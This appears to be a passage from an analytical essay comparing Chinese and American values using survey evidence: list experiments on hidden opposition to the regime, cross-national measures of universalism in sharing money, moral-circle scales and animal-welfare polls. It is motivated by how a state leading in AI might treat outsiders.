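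Other online experiments mostly fall between Tang's result and this one. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four common measures of support for the regime. Truex gives the range in their published version as 24.5 to 26.5 points. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users between April and June 2018, soon after China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and included a question about that decision.

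| | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13: trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: support for ending term limits | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, June 2020: support for Xi | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
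| Carter, Carter and Schick, June 2020: system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% | about 35 |

The term-limit figures leave out 464 people who answered the direct question with "neither support nor oppose". The list estimate of support among them was 44%, so the neutral answer probably concealed opposition in many cases.

Nicholson and Huang conclude that people exaggerate their trust in the central government but that a majority does trust it. But the list estimate of 76.7% has a wide 95% interval, from 56% to 97%, which includes the direct figure of 90.4%, so we can't rule out from this survey alone that people answered honestly about the central government. The evidence on term limits is stronger, because the direct figure of 59.6% is above the interval for the list estimate.

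Fear may not be the only reason people exaggerate. Nicholson and Huang used a short personality scale to identify people who adjust their behaviour to impress others. These people overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests some respondents were following a social norm of deference. The scale did not predict exaggeration about local government or term limits. Nicholson and Huang still think fear is probably the main cause.

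### When the list itself lowers the estimate

List questions are harder to answer than direct ones, and respondents' counting mistakes can look like hidden opposition. The best evidence of this comes from Russia, where Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments on support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015. In one experiment, people supported an average of 1.11 of three other politicians, and 1.92 when the list also included Putin. The difference implies 81% support for Putin, five points below the level found by asking directly, and the team concluded that his popularity was largely real. Carter, Carter and Schick cite the study as evidence that Chinese respondents hide far more than Russians do.

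When the Russian team repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, they found larger gaps, of 9 to 23 points (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues 2023, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*). Greater fear was a plausible explanation, because Russia had become more repressive. The team also ran placebo lists, in which the added name was someone Russians had little reason to be afraid to judge, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Any gap on a placebo list should come from the method. The results for June 2022 were as follows.

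| | Asked directly | List of political figures | List of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Putin | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| Support for Castro | 54% | 40% | 23% |

With lists of statements, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Unless Russians were as afraid to criticise Castro as Putin, the method itself was producing gaps of this size. Frye and colleagues attribute this to "artificial deflation", a tendency to undercount that worsens with longer lists. They think Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though they can't be sure.

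This is a serious problem for the largest Chinese estimates. Carter, Carter and Schick also used lists of statements, three harmless and one sensitive. Their gap of 28.5 points is slightly smaller than the Russian one for Castro. They checked whether adding the sensitive statement had changed people's answers to the others, and corrected for people at the ends of the scale. They don't report using a placebo list, which Frye and colleagues recommend as standard practice. The Russian error may not carry over to China, because the Russian interviews were in person and the Chinese surveys were online. Frye and colleagues mention an online Russian experiment in which the list inflated support for Putin.

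Random answering would also distort the results. Someone who picks a number at random from 0 to 3 averages 1.5, and someone who picks from 0 to 4 averages 2. The difference is 0.5, so random answers alone imply 50% support for any statement. If true support for Xi were 94% and half the respondents answered at random, the estimate would be 72%. Carter, Carter and Schick tested for carelessness by asking about hiking, travel and city life both directly and in a list. They classed around half their respondents as careless, but dropping them barely changed the results. Random answers also could not explain the Castro figures, since they would have pulled 54% toward 50%, not down to 23%.

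Some evidence also suggests that Chinese respondents do hide their views. Nicholson and Huang used the same harmless items for the central and local governments, so undercounting should have affected both about equally, but the gap was larger for the central government, which people have more reason to fear. In the June 2020 survey, ethnic minority respondents were slightly more likely than Han Chinese to say directly that they supported Xi, but the list estimate for them was about 20 points lower. Repression of minorities would explain this better than counting errors. Both comparisons are imprecise, and the second depends on only about 240 minority respondents.

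Chinese surveys probably overstate support for the government by more than Tang's 4 points, but 28.5 points may be too high. Truex thinks the published figures are almost certainly inflated but that the party still has broad support, and notes that no one has yet combined a good national sample with a valid method for sensitive questions.

### A stress test for the freedom result

These experiments measure support for a government, and a person could lie about that while answering honestly about freedom and security. The WVS question names no leader or party, so choosing freedom is probably less risky than criticising Xi.

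People who hide their criticism of the party may not want much more freedom. Truex describes research by Jee and Zhang, who combined interviews with an online survey that used a method for asking sensitive questions. About 42% of respondents opposed the present authoritarian system, but roughly half of those also rejected multi-party democracy. Many of these critics owed their status to the state and worried about losing that status under a democracy.

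As a stress test, we can still assume that people hid a preference for freedom as often as Carter, Carter and Schick's respondents appeared to hide their opposition. Adding 28.5 points to the 7% who chose freedom gives 35.5%, compared with 71% of Americans, which shrinks the gap from 64 points to 35.5. The 35-point correction from the question about China's system of government would raise the Chinese figure to 42% and leave a gap of 29 points. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the 28.5-point correction reduces the distance between the two averages from about 2.0 standard deviations to 0.9.

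If fear alone explained the whole difference, about 69% of the Chinese respondents who chose security (64 ÷ 93) would have been hiding a preference for freedom. By comparison, about 32% of professed support for the regime appeared to be false in the 2020 surveys, even assuming that counting errors had no effect.

The correction makes a bigger difference to comparisons with other countries. At 35.5%, China would be level with the Czech Republic and not far below the European Union average. If the largest estimate of Chinese preference falsification is right, then Americans are the unusual ones. But this figure would also put mainland China about ten points above Hong Kong, where people had less reason to guard their answers in 2018. That is possible, but it suggests the correction is too large. Indonesia, a democracy, also has a similar result, which shows that a public can favour security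 this strongly without fearing a one-party state.

Researchers could test this directly by adding "freedom is more important than security" to a list of harmless statements. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be 12 points, small enough to tell 7% from 35%. Adding a placebo statement that about as many people agree with would show whether the list itself was distorting the count. Running the experiment in the United States would also show whether Americans exaggerate their preference for freedom over security.

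The same correction would reduce confidence in the Chinese government from 95% to 66.5%, still more than twice the American figure of 31%.

### What anonymity cannot remove

Even people with nothing to fear may not give their own opinion. Truex quotes Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys in China, as warning that respondents sometimes treat a questionnaire as an exam and try to guess the "standard" answer. Chinese schools test pupils on party ideology, which may encourage the habit. Someone who thinks security is the correct answer might choose it even in an anonymous survey.

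A sincere answer can also mean something different from what a foreign reader assumes. *Decoding Political Trust in China* (Li, 2021) examines a national survey of 3,473 people, 85% of whom said they trusted the central government. Li argues that this answer mostly expresses a belief that the top leaders mean well, and that trust in local government shows whether people think those leaders can control their officials. Combining the two answers, Li estimates that the 85% is made up of 18% of respondents who trust the leadership fully, 34% who trust its intentions more than its abilities, and 33% who are sceptical of both. Li's later book, *Political Trust in China*, describes such trust as a non-binding hope, because citizens can't withdraw it through free and fair elections.

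Schooling and censorship can change what people believe, as well as what they are willing to say. Someone who has learned since childhood that weak government leads to chaos, and has rarely read a good argument against this, may sincerely choose security. That preference would show up as genuine in a list experiment. In Carter, Carter and Schick's list experiments, people with a college education were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the regime than those who had left school after the early years of middle school. Their lessons may have persuaded them, but graduates have also done well in the job market and may be grateful for it.

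American schools teach children to value freedom, and few people would say this makes Americans' answers about freedom untruthful. But Americans can easily find people who disagree with what they were taught, while the Chinese government blocks or deletes much of the disagreement. So even if Chinese people answer honestly now, they might answer differently after years of open debate.

If fear produced the 93%, people could start expressing different preferences within weeks of seeing others speak out, as happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. Preferences learned in childhood would change far more slowly, and the present government can keep shaping what the next generation wants while it remains in power. Chinese people's values may therefore be better evidence of what the government has taught them than of what they would stop it from doing.

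## How people in 60 countries share money between their own group and strangers

It is safer for Chinese respondents to say how they would divide money between a friend and a stranger than to judge their government, so fear should distort their answers less. The answers are also relevant to how a state with a lasting lead in AI might treat foreigners.

In *Universalism*, the economists Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) report the first large worldwide study of how far people treat strangers the same as members of their own group, which they call universalism. Their Global Universalism Survey covers 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed nearly all of them by telephone between September 2020 and February 2021, and used in-person interviews only in India and Pakistan.

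### What the interviewers asked

Respondents imagined they had earned $1,000 and had to give all of it to two other people, who had the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country, and the other belonged to the respondent's own group, as a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Each respondent made this choice for two of these five groups, picked at random, and then divided the money once more between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. The researchers scaled the sum to local incomes, so Americans divided $1,000 and Chinese respondents 2,000 yuan.

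A person's score is the percentage of the money they give to the more distant recipient. Zero means everything goes to the closer recipient, and 50 means an equal split. Domestic universalism is the average score on the questions about people in the same country, and foreign universalism is the score on the question about a compatriot and a foreigner. The composite score is the average of the two.

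Because respondents can't keep any of the money, the score doesn't measure generosity. Someone who loves all humanity and someone who cares about nobody would both split the money equally, so a country of universalists might treat everyone equally well or equally badly. The score also doesn't measure concern for animals or future people, because the recipients were all living people.

### From money to moral weights

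Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to interpret the answers. Suppose a respondent puts a weight a_G on the well-being of the group member and a_S on that of the stranger. Let x be the fraction of the money that goes to the group member, and suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of money, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The respondent then chooses x to maximise

a_G ln(x) + a_S ln(1 − x).

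At the best split, moving another dollar in either direction brings no gain, which means that a_G / x = a_S / (1 − x). Rearranging gives

x = a_G / (a_G + a_S).

The ratio of the two weights therefore equals the ratio of the two amounts. Someone who gives 26% to the stranger and 74% to the group member weights the group member about 2.8 times as heavily (74/26).

The ratios depend on the assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of money. If extra money loses its value faster (well-being of −1/x instead of ln x), every ratio is squared, as shown in the last column of the table. The American figure is an estimate, explained below.

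| | Share to the more distant person | Ratio of weights, logarithmic model | Ratio if money loses value faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, India, Israel | about 26% | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| All respondents | 37% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| United States | about 40% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Ethiopia | 46% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The countries are in the same order in both columns only because both are based on the assumption that people everywhere agree on how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets more of it. A public that strongly disliked unequal outcomes would split the money fairly evenly even if it cared much more about its own group.

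Country averages also don't show how much individuals differ. About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the more distant person a fifth or less overall. Suppose everybody in one country gives strangers 26%, while in another 52% of people are perfect universalists, who split equally, and 48% give strangers nothing. Both countries score 26, and the model would assign both a ratio of 2.8, even though nobody in the second country has that ratio.

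Cappelen and colleagues tested whether people favour their friends and family while believing that they ought to be impartial. Interviewers asked a random half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The average share for the group member was 63.4% with the ordinary wording and only 0.6 points lower with the moral one. *Moral universalism*, the researchers' VoxEU summary for general readers, concludes that people who divide the money differently mostly disagree about what is right. If so, appeals to conscience would do little to make a public more impartial, at least without new arguments.

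### China and the United States

China has the lowest average of the 60 countries. On a chart by Cappelen and colleagues, the United States is 19th highest, between the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The chart doesn't give exact figures for most countries, but the national averages centre on about 38, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the United States should score around 40.

The American and Chinese averages are therefore about 14 points apart. Nationality accounts for only 8.4% of the variation in people's scores. This implies a standard deviation of about 14 points within a typical country, so the two averages are roughly one standard deviation apart, about half the distance in the bell-curve model of the choice between freedom and security. But each person's score comes from only three answers, so some of the variation between individuals must be noise. Without that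 noise, the gap would probably be somewhat larger than one standard deviation.

The domestic and foreign scores also appear only on the chart, but Cappelen and colleagues describe how they vary by region. East Asians are more universalist when both recipients live in their own country, while Western Europeans stand out for how equally they treat foreigners. If China follows the East Asian pattern, its domestic score is above 26 and its foreign score is below 26. Unless the American scores follow the same pattern, the two countries would then differ more over foreigners than over fellow citizens. A difference over foreigners is more worrying if the concern is how a dominant state would treat the rest of the world.

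Some of the gap may come from how the survey was done in China. Interviewers there replaced the question about people of the same ethnic background with another one, because of local restrictions on data collection or similar obstacles. People in most countries favour relatives, friends and neighbours more than people who merely share their ethnicity, so the change may have lowered China's domestic score, though probably by no more than a point or two. The Chinese respondents were also much younger, with a median age of 31 against 56 for the Americans. Gallup weighted the answers to correct for this, but any age difference left uncorrected would have raised China's score, because in the full sample a 20-year-old gives the more distant person 4.7 points more than an 80-year-old does.

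The United States and China switch places when the question is asked differently. *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection* (Bai, Gauri and Fiske, 2021) reports a survey of nationally representative samples in eight countries, including these two. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with statements such as "It is wrong to always prioritize our citizens over people in other countries." On the five statements about sharing benefits with the world, Americans had the lowest average score, at 2.93. The overall average was 3.39, and Spaniards scored highest, at 4.01.

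Several of these statements concern sacrifices by the respondent's own country, such as accepting a lower standard of living to increase global equality. Americans have more to lose from that than Chinese people do, and Bai and colleagues suggest that Americans see their country as a donor. In the Global Universalism Survey, sharing with a foreigner costs the respondent nothing. That survey may therefore be the better measure of impartiality, but the eight-country survey is closer to the choice a rich state would face in deciding how much of its AI wealth to give away. Agreeing with a statement is also easier than dividing a sum of money, and people in some countries tend to agree with statements more readily than people in others.

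Bai and colleagues found much less disagreement about harm. Respondents averaged 5.27 out of 6 on four statements about protecting foreigners, including one on whether killing foreign civilians by accident is as bad as losing one's own, and 95% were on the cosmopolitan side of the midpoint. Publics that would share little with foreigners may still object to hurting them. A dominant state that followed such a public's views might neglect the rest of the world without attacking it.

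### Testing the measure

The Global Universalism Survey asked people about hypothetical money. In earlier American research, Enke and two co-authors found that people's answers to similar questions correlated strongly with their choices with real money. Americans who were more universalist also gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. This is good evidence that the hypothetical answers reflect real behaviour in the United States, but no one has run the same checks in China.

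Gallup had separately asked respondents whether they had helped a stranger in the past month, so the universalism scores can be compared with reported behavior in every country. More people report helping in countries where the average score is higher, but the correlation is modest (r = 0.36, or about 13% of the variation between countries). Within countries, people who score 50 are 6 percentage points more likely to have helped than people who score 0, which is a small difference given that these scores are at opposite ends of the usual range. A very close match would be surprising, though, because helping also depends on overall kindness and on how often people meet strangers in need.

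Trust provides a stronger check. The radius of trust is how far people's trust extends beyond those they know. Researchers usually measure it with the World Values Survey, as average trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances minus average trust in people they have just met, foreigners and people of another religion. A large difference means a narrow radius. Cappelen and colleagues found that the difference is smaller in more universalist countries (r = −0.41), and that the correlation is stronger among countries with similar incomes (r = −0.64).

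The two surveys used different people and different questions, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that it comes from respondents trying to look virtuous. But it could arise if people in some countries think it respectable to say that they trust foreigners and share equally with them. A general tendency to agree with everything is less likely to explain the match, because the subtraction largely removes that effect.

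The most serious problem is that the researchers had to alter the data. In 11% of the decisions, respondents gave more to the stranger than to the member of their own group. Some people may really want to do this, but among those who gave strangers more than half, the ones who gave the most were the least likely to have helped a stranger, the opposite of the pattern among everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues infer that many of these answers were reversed because either the respondent or the interviewer had confused the two recipients.

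They therefore reversed the answers of anyone who gave the stranger more than half in at least half of the decisions and never gave the stranger less than half. For example, 80% to the stranger became 20%. This changed the scores of 4,328 people, or 6.8% of the sample. The most common pattern among them was giving everything to the stranger every time. The researchers also tried dropping these people, along with an equal number with opposite scores, and got almost identical results.

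The correction is plausible, since few people would give a stranger everything and their own family nothing, but it greatly changes some countries' rankings. India is the most universalist of the 60 countries before the correction and the third least after it. Vietnam drops from eighth place to 52nd, and Uganda from 14th to 56th, while the United States rises from 33rd to 19th. China is last either way, so its position below the United States doesn't depend on the correction, but the size of the gap may. The corrected scores predict helping strangers, but this is weaker evidence for the measure because the researchers used the question about helping strangers to justify the correction.

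*How to properly measure moral universalism* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2026) also criticizes the wording, mainly that of an earlier American version, which told respondents to assume both recipients had the same income. The paper points out that $50 buys much more in Ethiopia than in the United States. An American who wanted both recipients to benefit equally might give the fellow American more dollars for that reason alone.

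The 60-country survey specified the same standard of living, which answers part of this objection, but a given sum still buys different amounts in different places. In the logarithmic model, these price differences don't change the best split, because higher prices reduce the value of every amount equally. If people try to equalise what the money buys, the bias should lower foreign universalism most in expensive countries such as the United States, so correcting for it would widen the gap with China.

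Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also note that a "stranger" may belong to the respondent's own group. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so when an American Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, both recipients are probably Christians. This makes an equal split more attractive and inflates the domestic score. Similarly, a random person from anywhere in the world has a fair chance of being Chinese or Indian, which should inflate those two countries' foreign scores, though China's is still the lowest in the survey.

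### Why income was a surprise

Before this survey, many cultural psychologists believed that people in rich Western countries were unusually universalist. Joseph Henrich and others argued that the Western Church had broken up extended families over the centuries, which left people with fewer relatives to rely on and more reason to deal fairly with strangers. Most of the evidence was indirect or came from small samples, and few researchers had asked representative samples in poor countries the same direct questions.

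Cappelen and colleagues found that people in richer countries were slightly less universalist (r = −0.24). This relationship came entirely from the domestic questions (r = −0.43), while foreign universalism had no relationship with income (r = −0.01). The 16 highest-scoring countries are in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. Norway, in 17th place, is the highest-scoring rich Western country, and Germany and France are in the bottom third. High scores in sub-Saharan Africa explain some but not all of the negative relationship with income.

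In rich Western countries, graduates and city dwellers are more universalist than other people, by a little under one point. In poorer countries, graduates give the more distant person about 1.4 points less than other people do, and city dwellers also give slightly less. This suggests that education and city life don't make people impartial everywhere. Before seeing the data, Cappelen and colleagues had predicted that both groups would be more universalist worldwide.

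The data support the extended-family explanation better than the idea that wealth makes people impartial. Among countries with similar incomes, universalism is lower where people's ancestors had tighter family networks (r = −0.42) and where marriage between cousins is common today (r = −0.44). It is higher where more of the population is Christian (r = 0.55), which helps to explain why some poor countries, such as Zambia and Brazil, score high. Universalism is also lower where people's ancestors relied on irrigation (r = −0.38). One explanation is that farmers who shared canals had to cooperate closely with their neighbours, which gave them less reason to value strangers equally. These are only correlations, and there are exceptions, such as Morocco, which ranks sixth, and Iraq, which ranks 14th.

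The comparison between countries shows no link between income and concern for outsiders, so it doesn't support the assumption, which people sometimes make, that this concern would grow if AI made everyone rich. It doesn't refute the assumption either, because a country's income today reflects its whole history, and a sudden rise in wealth might affect people differently.

### The effect of democracy

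Some of these explanations reach back centuries, which would make values slow to change, but democracy might change them within a lifetime. The philosopher John Rawls argued that living under fair institutions gives people obligations to their fellow citizens, and choosing leaders together might also weaken divisions between groups. Cappelen and colleagues found that among countries with similar incomes, the more democratic ones are more universalist (r = 0.42). But the correlation is only 0.22 without the adjustment for income, and two of the three least universalist countries, India and Israel, hold competitive elections.

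Countries differ in too many ways for this to show cause and effect, so the researchers also compared age groups. Suppose one country became democratic in 1980 and another stopped being democratic in 2000. Younger people have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than older people in the first country, and a smaller share in the second. If democracy makes people universalist, the young should be unusually universalist for their age in the first country and unusually parochial in the second. Comparing age groups removes the effects of anything that influences everyone in a country equally, such as its religious history, and of anything that influences people of a given age equally everywhere.

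The researchers gave each respondent their country's average democracy score over their lifetime, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 0.38 points more universalism (standard error 0.10). If the score in the invented country that became democratic in 1980 jumped from 0 to 10 that year, a 60-year-old in 2020 would have a lifetime average of 6.7 and a 20-year-old would have 10. The model predicts that the 20-year-old would give strangers about 1.3 points more because of this difference.

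Migrants living in the same country face the same laws and live among the same people, but some come from democracies and others from dictatorships. Among 2,741 migrants, each additional point on the home country's democracy score was associated with 0.20 points more universalism, or 0.28 after adjusting for the home country's income. The association was stronger for domestic universalism, at 0.45. For foreign universalism it was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, so there may be no association.

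Both comparisons have weaknesses. People who leave a dictatorship are not typical of those who stay, and migrants bring the rest of their culture with them as well as their experience of government. Democracy also tends to arrive with a freer press and different schooling, which could be the real causes. The researchers did not preregister either analysis. Most importantly, the result for age groups depends on reversing the suspect answers. Without that correction, the estimate falls from 0.38 to 0.11, with a standard error of 0.11, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimates for migrants hardly change. Cappelen and colleagues call the evidence tentative, which seems right.

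Even taken at face value, the effect of living under democracy is too small to explain most of the difference between China and the United States. A whole life at the top of the democracy scale instead of the bottom would add 3.8 points, about a quarter of the estimated 14-point gap. Among migrants, the figure is 2 to 3 points. A democratic China might therefore become somewhat more universalist over a generation or two, mostly in how people treated one another and less clearly in how they treated foreigners.

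But if the effect is real, a forecast can't treat public values as fixed, because a country's form of government would partly shape them, as schooling and censorship do. Over several generations, people's present scores would matter less than the institutions their grandchildren grow up under. A lead in AI could also let a state spread its institutions to other countries, which would gradually change values there too. Values in the United States would also change if it became less democratic.

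### Universalism and politics

People's willingness to share with strangers can affect a state's behaviour only if it influences what they want from their government. Cappelen and colleagues report that it does in rich Western countries. Respondents rated several policy statements on a four-point scale, and the table shows the average difference in support between people who give strangers nothing and people who split the money equally.

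| Policy | Rich Western countries | Other rich countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce inequality at home | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Help the poor worldwide, not mainly at home | +0.37 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Protect the global environment, not mainly the national one | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Accept immigrants in the country | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| Less emphasis on a strong military | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.01 |

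In the West, some of these differences are larger than those between graduates and other people. In poorer countries, universalism barely predicts political views, and only its effects on views on global poverty and the global environment are clearly different from zero. Careless answers don't seem to explain this pattern, because universalism predicts helping a stranger about equally well in rich and poor countries. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people outside the West may base their political views on other things, or that Western politicians talk more about the choice between one's own group and everyone else.

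The domestic and foreign scores also predict different views. Support for reducing inequality at home is associated with domestic universalism. Opposition to a strong military is associated with foreign universalism but has no clear link to the domestic score. The foreign score is therefore more useful for anticipating what a public would want its state to do abroad, but democracy's effect on that score is also the least certain.

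In *Universalism and Political Representation*, Enke, Fisman and colleagues measured the universalism of each US congressional district by how steeply its charitable giving declined with social distance, so they used real donations rather than hypothetical ones. More universalist districts gave Democrats more votes, and their representatives voted differently in Congress from those of less universalist districts, even within the same party.

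There is no comparable evidence for China. The survey groups it with the poorer countries, where universalism and political views are nearly unrelated. The restrictions that removed the question about ethnicity also kept interviewers from asking Chinese respondents what their government should do.

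## Moral concern for outsiders, animals and nature in 36 countries

The 60-country survey on sharing money covered only concern for other people. Psychologists use the Moral Expansiveness Scale to study concern for animals and nature as well. The scale measures the size of a person's moral circle. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) first tested it on Americans.

### How the scale works

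Respondents see a picture of concentric circles and place each of 30 beings in one of four zones. The inner circle is for beings that deserve the highest concern, whose welfare the respondent feels personally responsible for. The outer circle is for beings that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes are for beings that deserve minimal concern and create no obligation. Respondents place a being outside the boundary if they would find any concern for it "extreme or nonsensical".

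The four zones are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Someone who puts a close friend in the inner circle (3), a dolphin in the outer circle (2) and a coral reef at the fringes (1) gets 6 points for the three. The 30 beings fall into ten categories of three, so each category is worth up to 9 points and the total runs from 0 to 90. Here are the scores of two invented respondents, Ruth and Karl.

| Category | Ruth | Karl |
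|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 9 | 9 |
| Members of one's own group | 7 | 6 |
| Revered people | 6 | 4 |
| Stigmatised people | 6 | 3 |
| Members of other groups | 7 | 2 |
| Villains | 2 | 0 |
| Highly sentient animals | 3 | 8 |
| Less sentient animals | 1 | 4 |
| Natural environments | 3 | 6 |
| Plants | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **45** | **45** |

Ruth scored 7 for members of other groups because she put one of the three in the inner circle and the other two in the outer circle.

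In the first American test, 117 people had an average score of 44.2. They showed the most concern for family and friends, then for other people, then for animals and nature, and the least for villains. Marshall (2025), a review of research on moral circles, finds a similar order across cultures, with friends and family ahead of outgroups and animals. In later tests by Crimston and colleagues, people with higher scores were more willing to say they would give up their lives for others, and they volunteered more. The volunteering is better evidence because it takes time and effort.

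### China and the United States in the 36-country study

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the scale to 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries in 2018 and 2019 (*Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, 2022). The sample includes mainland China, Hong Kong and two American sites, one in the North and one in the South. But the respondents came from university pools, their average age was 21.6, and 63% were women, so the results are better evidence about students than about whole publics.

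The average score was 45.9, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Kirkland and colleagues show the country averages on a chart but don't discuss the Chinese or American ones. They report that nationality accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores, roughly half its share in the survey on sharing money. This implies that country averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 3 points.

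With around 160 people per university, the margin of error on a difference between two samples is also about 3 points, so an ordinary difference between China and the United States would be hard to detect in this study. The highest and lowest of the 41 samples might be 11 points apart, but even their scores would overlap by about two-thirds, compared with 36% for Chinese and American answers on freedom and security.

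Kirkland and colleagues mainly wanted to know which social conditions go with smaller moral circles. They asked people how much they trusted most other people, whether shared moral standards were breaking down, whether their leaders were legitimate and effective, and how wide the gap was between rich and poor. The table shows the change in score for a one-unit increase in each answer, with 95% intervals.

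| | Between people in the same country | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in most people | +0.88 (0.56 to 1.21) | +0.25 (−0.70 to 1.20) |
| Sense of social breakdown | −0.36 (−0.68 to −0.03) | +0.10 (−1.00 to 1.20) |
| Sense that leadership is failing | −0.15 (−0.47 to 0.18) | −0.11 (−1.04 to 0.82) |
| Perceived gap between rich and poor | −0.53 (−0.86 to −0.20) | +0.78 (−0.09 to 1.64) |

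Within a country, people who trust others less, see more social breakdown or perceive a wider gap between rich and poor have smaller moral circles. The differences are tiny. Respondents rated their trust from 1 to 7, and even if the study's estimate is for each full step on that scale, the most trusting people's moral circles would score only about 5 points out of 90 above those of the least trusting. The study can't show whether trust widens the moral circle or a wide moral circle makes people more trusting.

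None of the effects is clear in comparisons between countries, and the one for the perceived wealth gap points the other way. The study therefore does not show that more trusting or more equal countries have larger moral circles. National income, democracy and the murder rate were not clearly related to the scores either. People's opinion of their leaders made no clear difference within or between countries, so the 64-point gap between Chinese and American confidence in government is not a reason to expect their moral circles to differ.

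### What a total score hides

Ruth and Karl both score 45, but they would want very different things from a powerful state. Ruth cares about foreigners and refugees but little about animals, while Karl would protect animals and forests but cares little about people outside his own group. A country where everyone answered like Ruth would rank equally with one where everyone answered like Karl.

The choice of beings on the list also affects the ranking. Animals, plants and natural environments make up 12 of the 30 beings and account for 36 possible points, while members of other groups account for only 9. Someone who put every member of another group outside the moral boundary could still score 81 out of 90.

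Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos warned in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* that totals could hide differences of this kind. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues then looked for them in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025), using surveys of 7,443 students and national samples totalling about 640,000 people from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. At least 25% of respondents valued nature above humans, and about 35% valued humans above nature. People who put nature first were somewhat more biased against outgroups. But the researchers found no consistent evidence that concern for nature comes at the expense of concern for people, so Karl's combination of views is probably not typical of people who care about nature.

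Adapting the scale to a country can make totals even harder to compare. The Chinese version in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept only 18 beings, all human, so the maximum score is 54. It also replaced "member of opposing political party" with "member of a different organization". Zhao and colleagues focused more on how steeply concern falls with distance, measured as the gap between a person's average ratings for the inner circle and for the fringes. They connect this decline to an old description of Chinese society as ripples spreading from a stone thrown into a lake, with the self at the centre and obligations weakening outward. Among 301 Chinese adults recruited online, the gap was smaller for those who identified more with all humanity (r = −0.37). Americans also rank beings by closeness, and only a study that used the same items in both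 countries could show whether Chinese concern falls more steeply.

### What Chinese and Americans say about animals

Surveys on animal welfare give figures for both the United States and China. *International perceptions of animals and the importance of their welfare* (2022) covers 4,291 people in 14 countries, surveyed between April and October 2021. Respondents rated statements about animals, and how important the welfare of various species is, on scales from 1 to 7.

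| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals' welfare is important to me | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Pets' welfare is important to me | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| Laws protecting animals are important | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| I would pay more for kinder products if I could afford it | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Importance of human welfare | 6.74 | 6.08 |
| Importance of dogs' welfare | 6.13 | 5.98 |
| Importance of pigs' welfare | 5.67 | 5.54 |
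| Importance of chickens' welfare | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Importance of fish's welfare | 5.24 | 5.39 |

With 249 Chinese and 291 American respondents, the margin of error on the differences between percentages is about 6 points, so any of the four differences could be due to chance. Neither sample represents its country. Interviewers approached the Chinese respondents in public places, and 85% of those respondents had been to university. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. About 30% of the Chinese respondents said they didn't know what "animal welfare" meant, so the interviewers' definition may have shaped their answers.

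Chinese respondents rated human welfare further above animal welfare than Americans did. They put it 1.25 points above the welfare of chickens and 1.50 points above that of fish, the largest gaps in any of the 14 countries. The American gaps were 0.57 and 0.69. These were smaller partly because Americans gave human welfare the lowest rating of any country, which could as easily reflect careless answers as impartiality between species.

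An earlier survey found a larger difference. Faunalytics (2018), a non-profit that researches attitudes to animals, asked 5,218 people in Brazil, Russia, India, China and the United States whether they would support a law requiring more humane treatment of animals used for food. Support was 62% in the United States, according to the data company Statista, and 51% in China, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Statista also reports that 41% of Chinese respondents had no strong opinion. If all of them were neutral, about 8% of Chinese respondents opposed the law. Faunalytics' *Support For Farmed Animal Laws* puts opposition across the five countries at 12%.

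The 11-point gap in support therefore seems to come mostly from Chinese respondents who took no side. They may not have thought about the subject, may have been reluctant to give an opinion about a law, or may tend to choose the middle of a scale. If they are indifferent, a government could ignore animals without annoying many people, but the public would probably also accept better treatment of animals if its leaders chose it.

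### Western culture or wealth?

In the 14-country survey, an average of 89% of respondents in Australia, Britain and the United States said farmed animals' welfare was important to them, compared with 86% in the other 11 countries. Chile (97%) and Pakistan (95%) had the highest shares. These results fit neither the claim that Western publics are readier than others to include animals in their moral circle nor the rival explanation that concern for animals rises with wealth well. The rival explanation is in line with Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, and it implies that Chinese attitudes should move toward Western ones as China gets richer.

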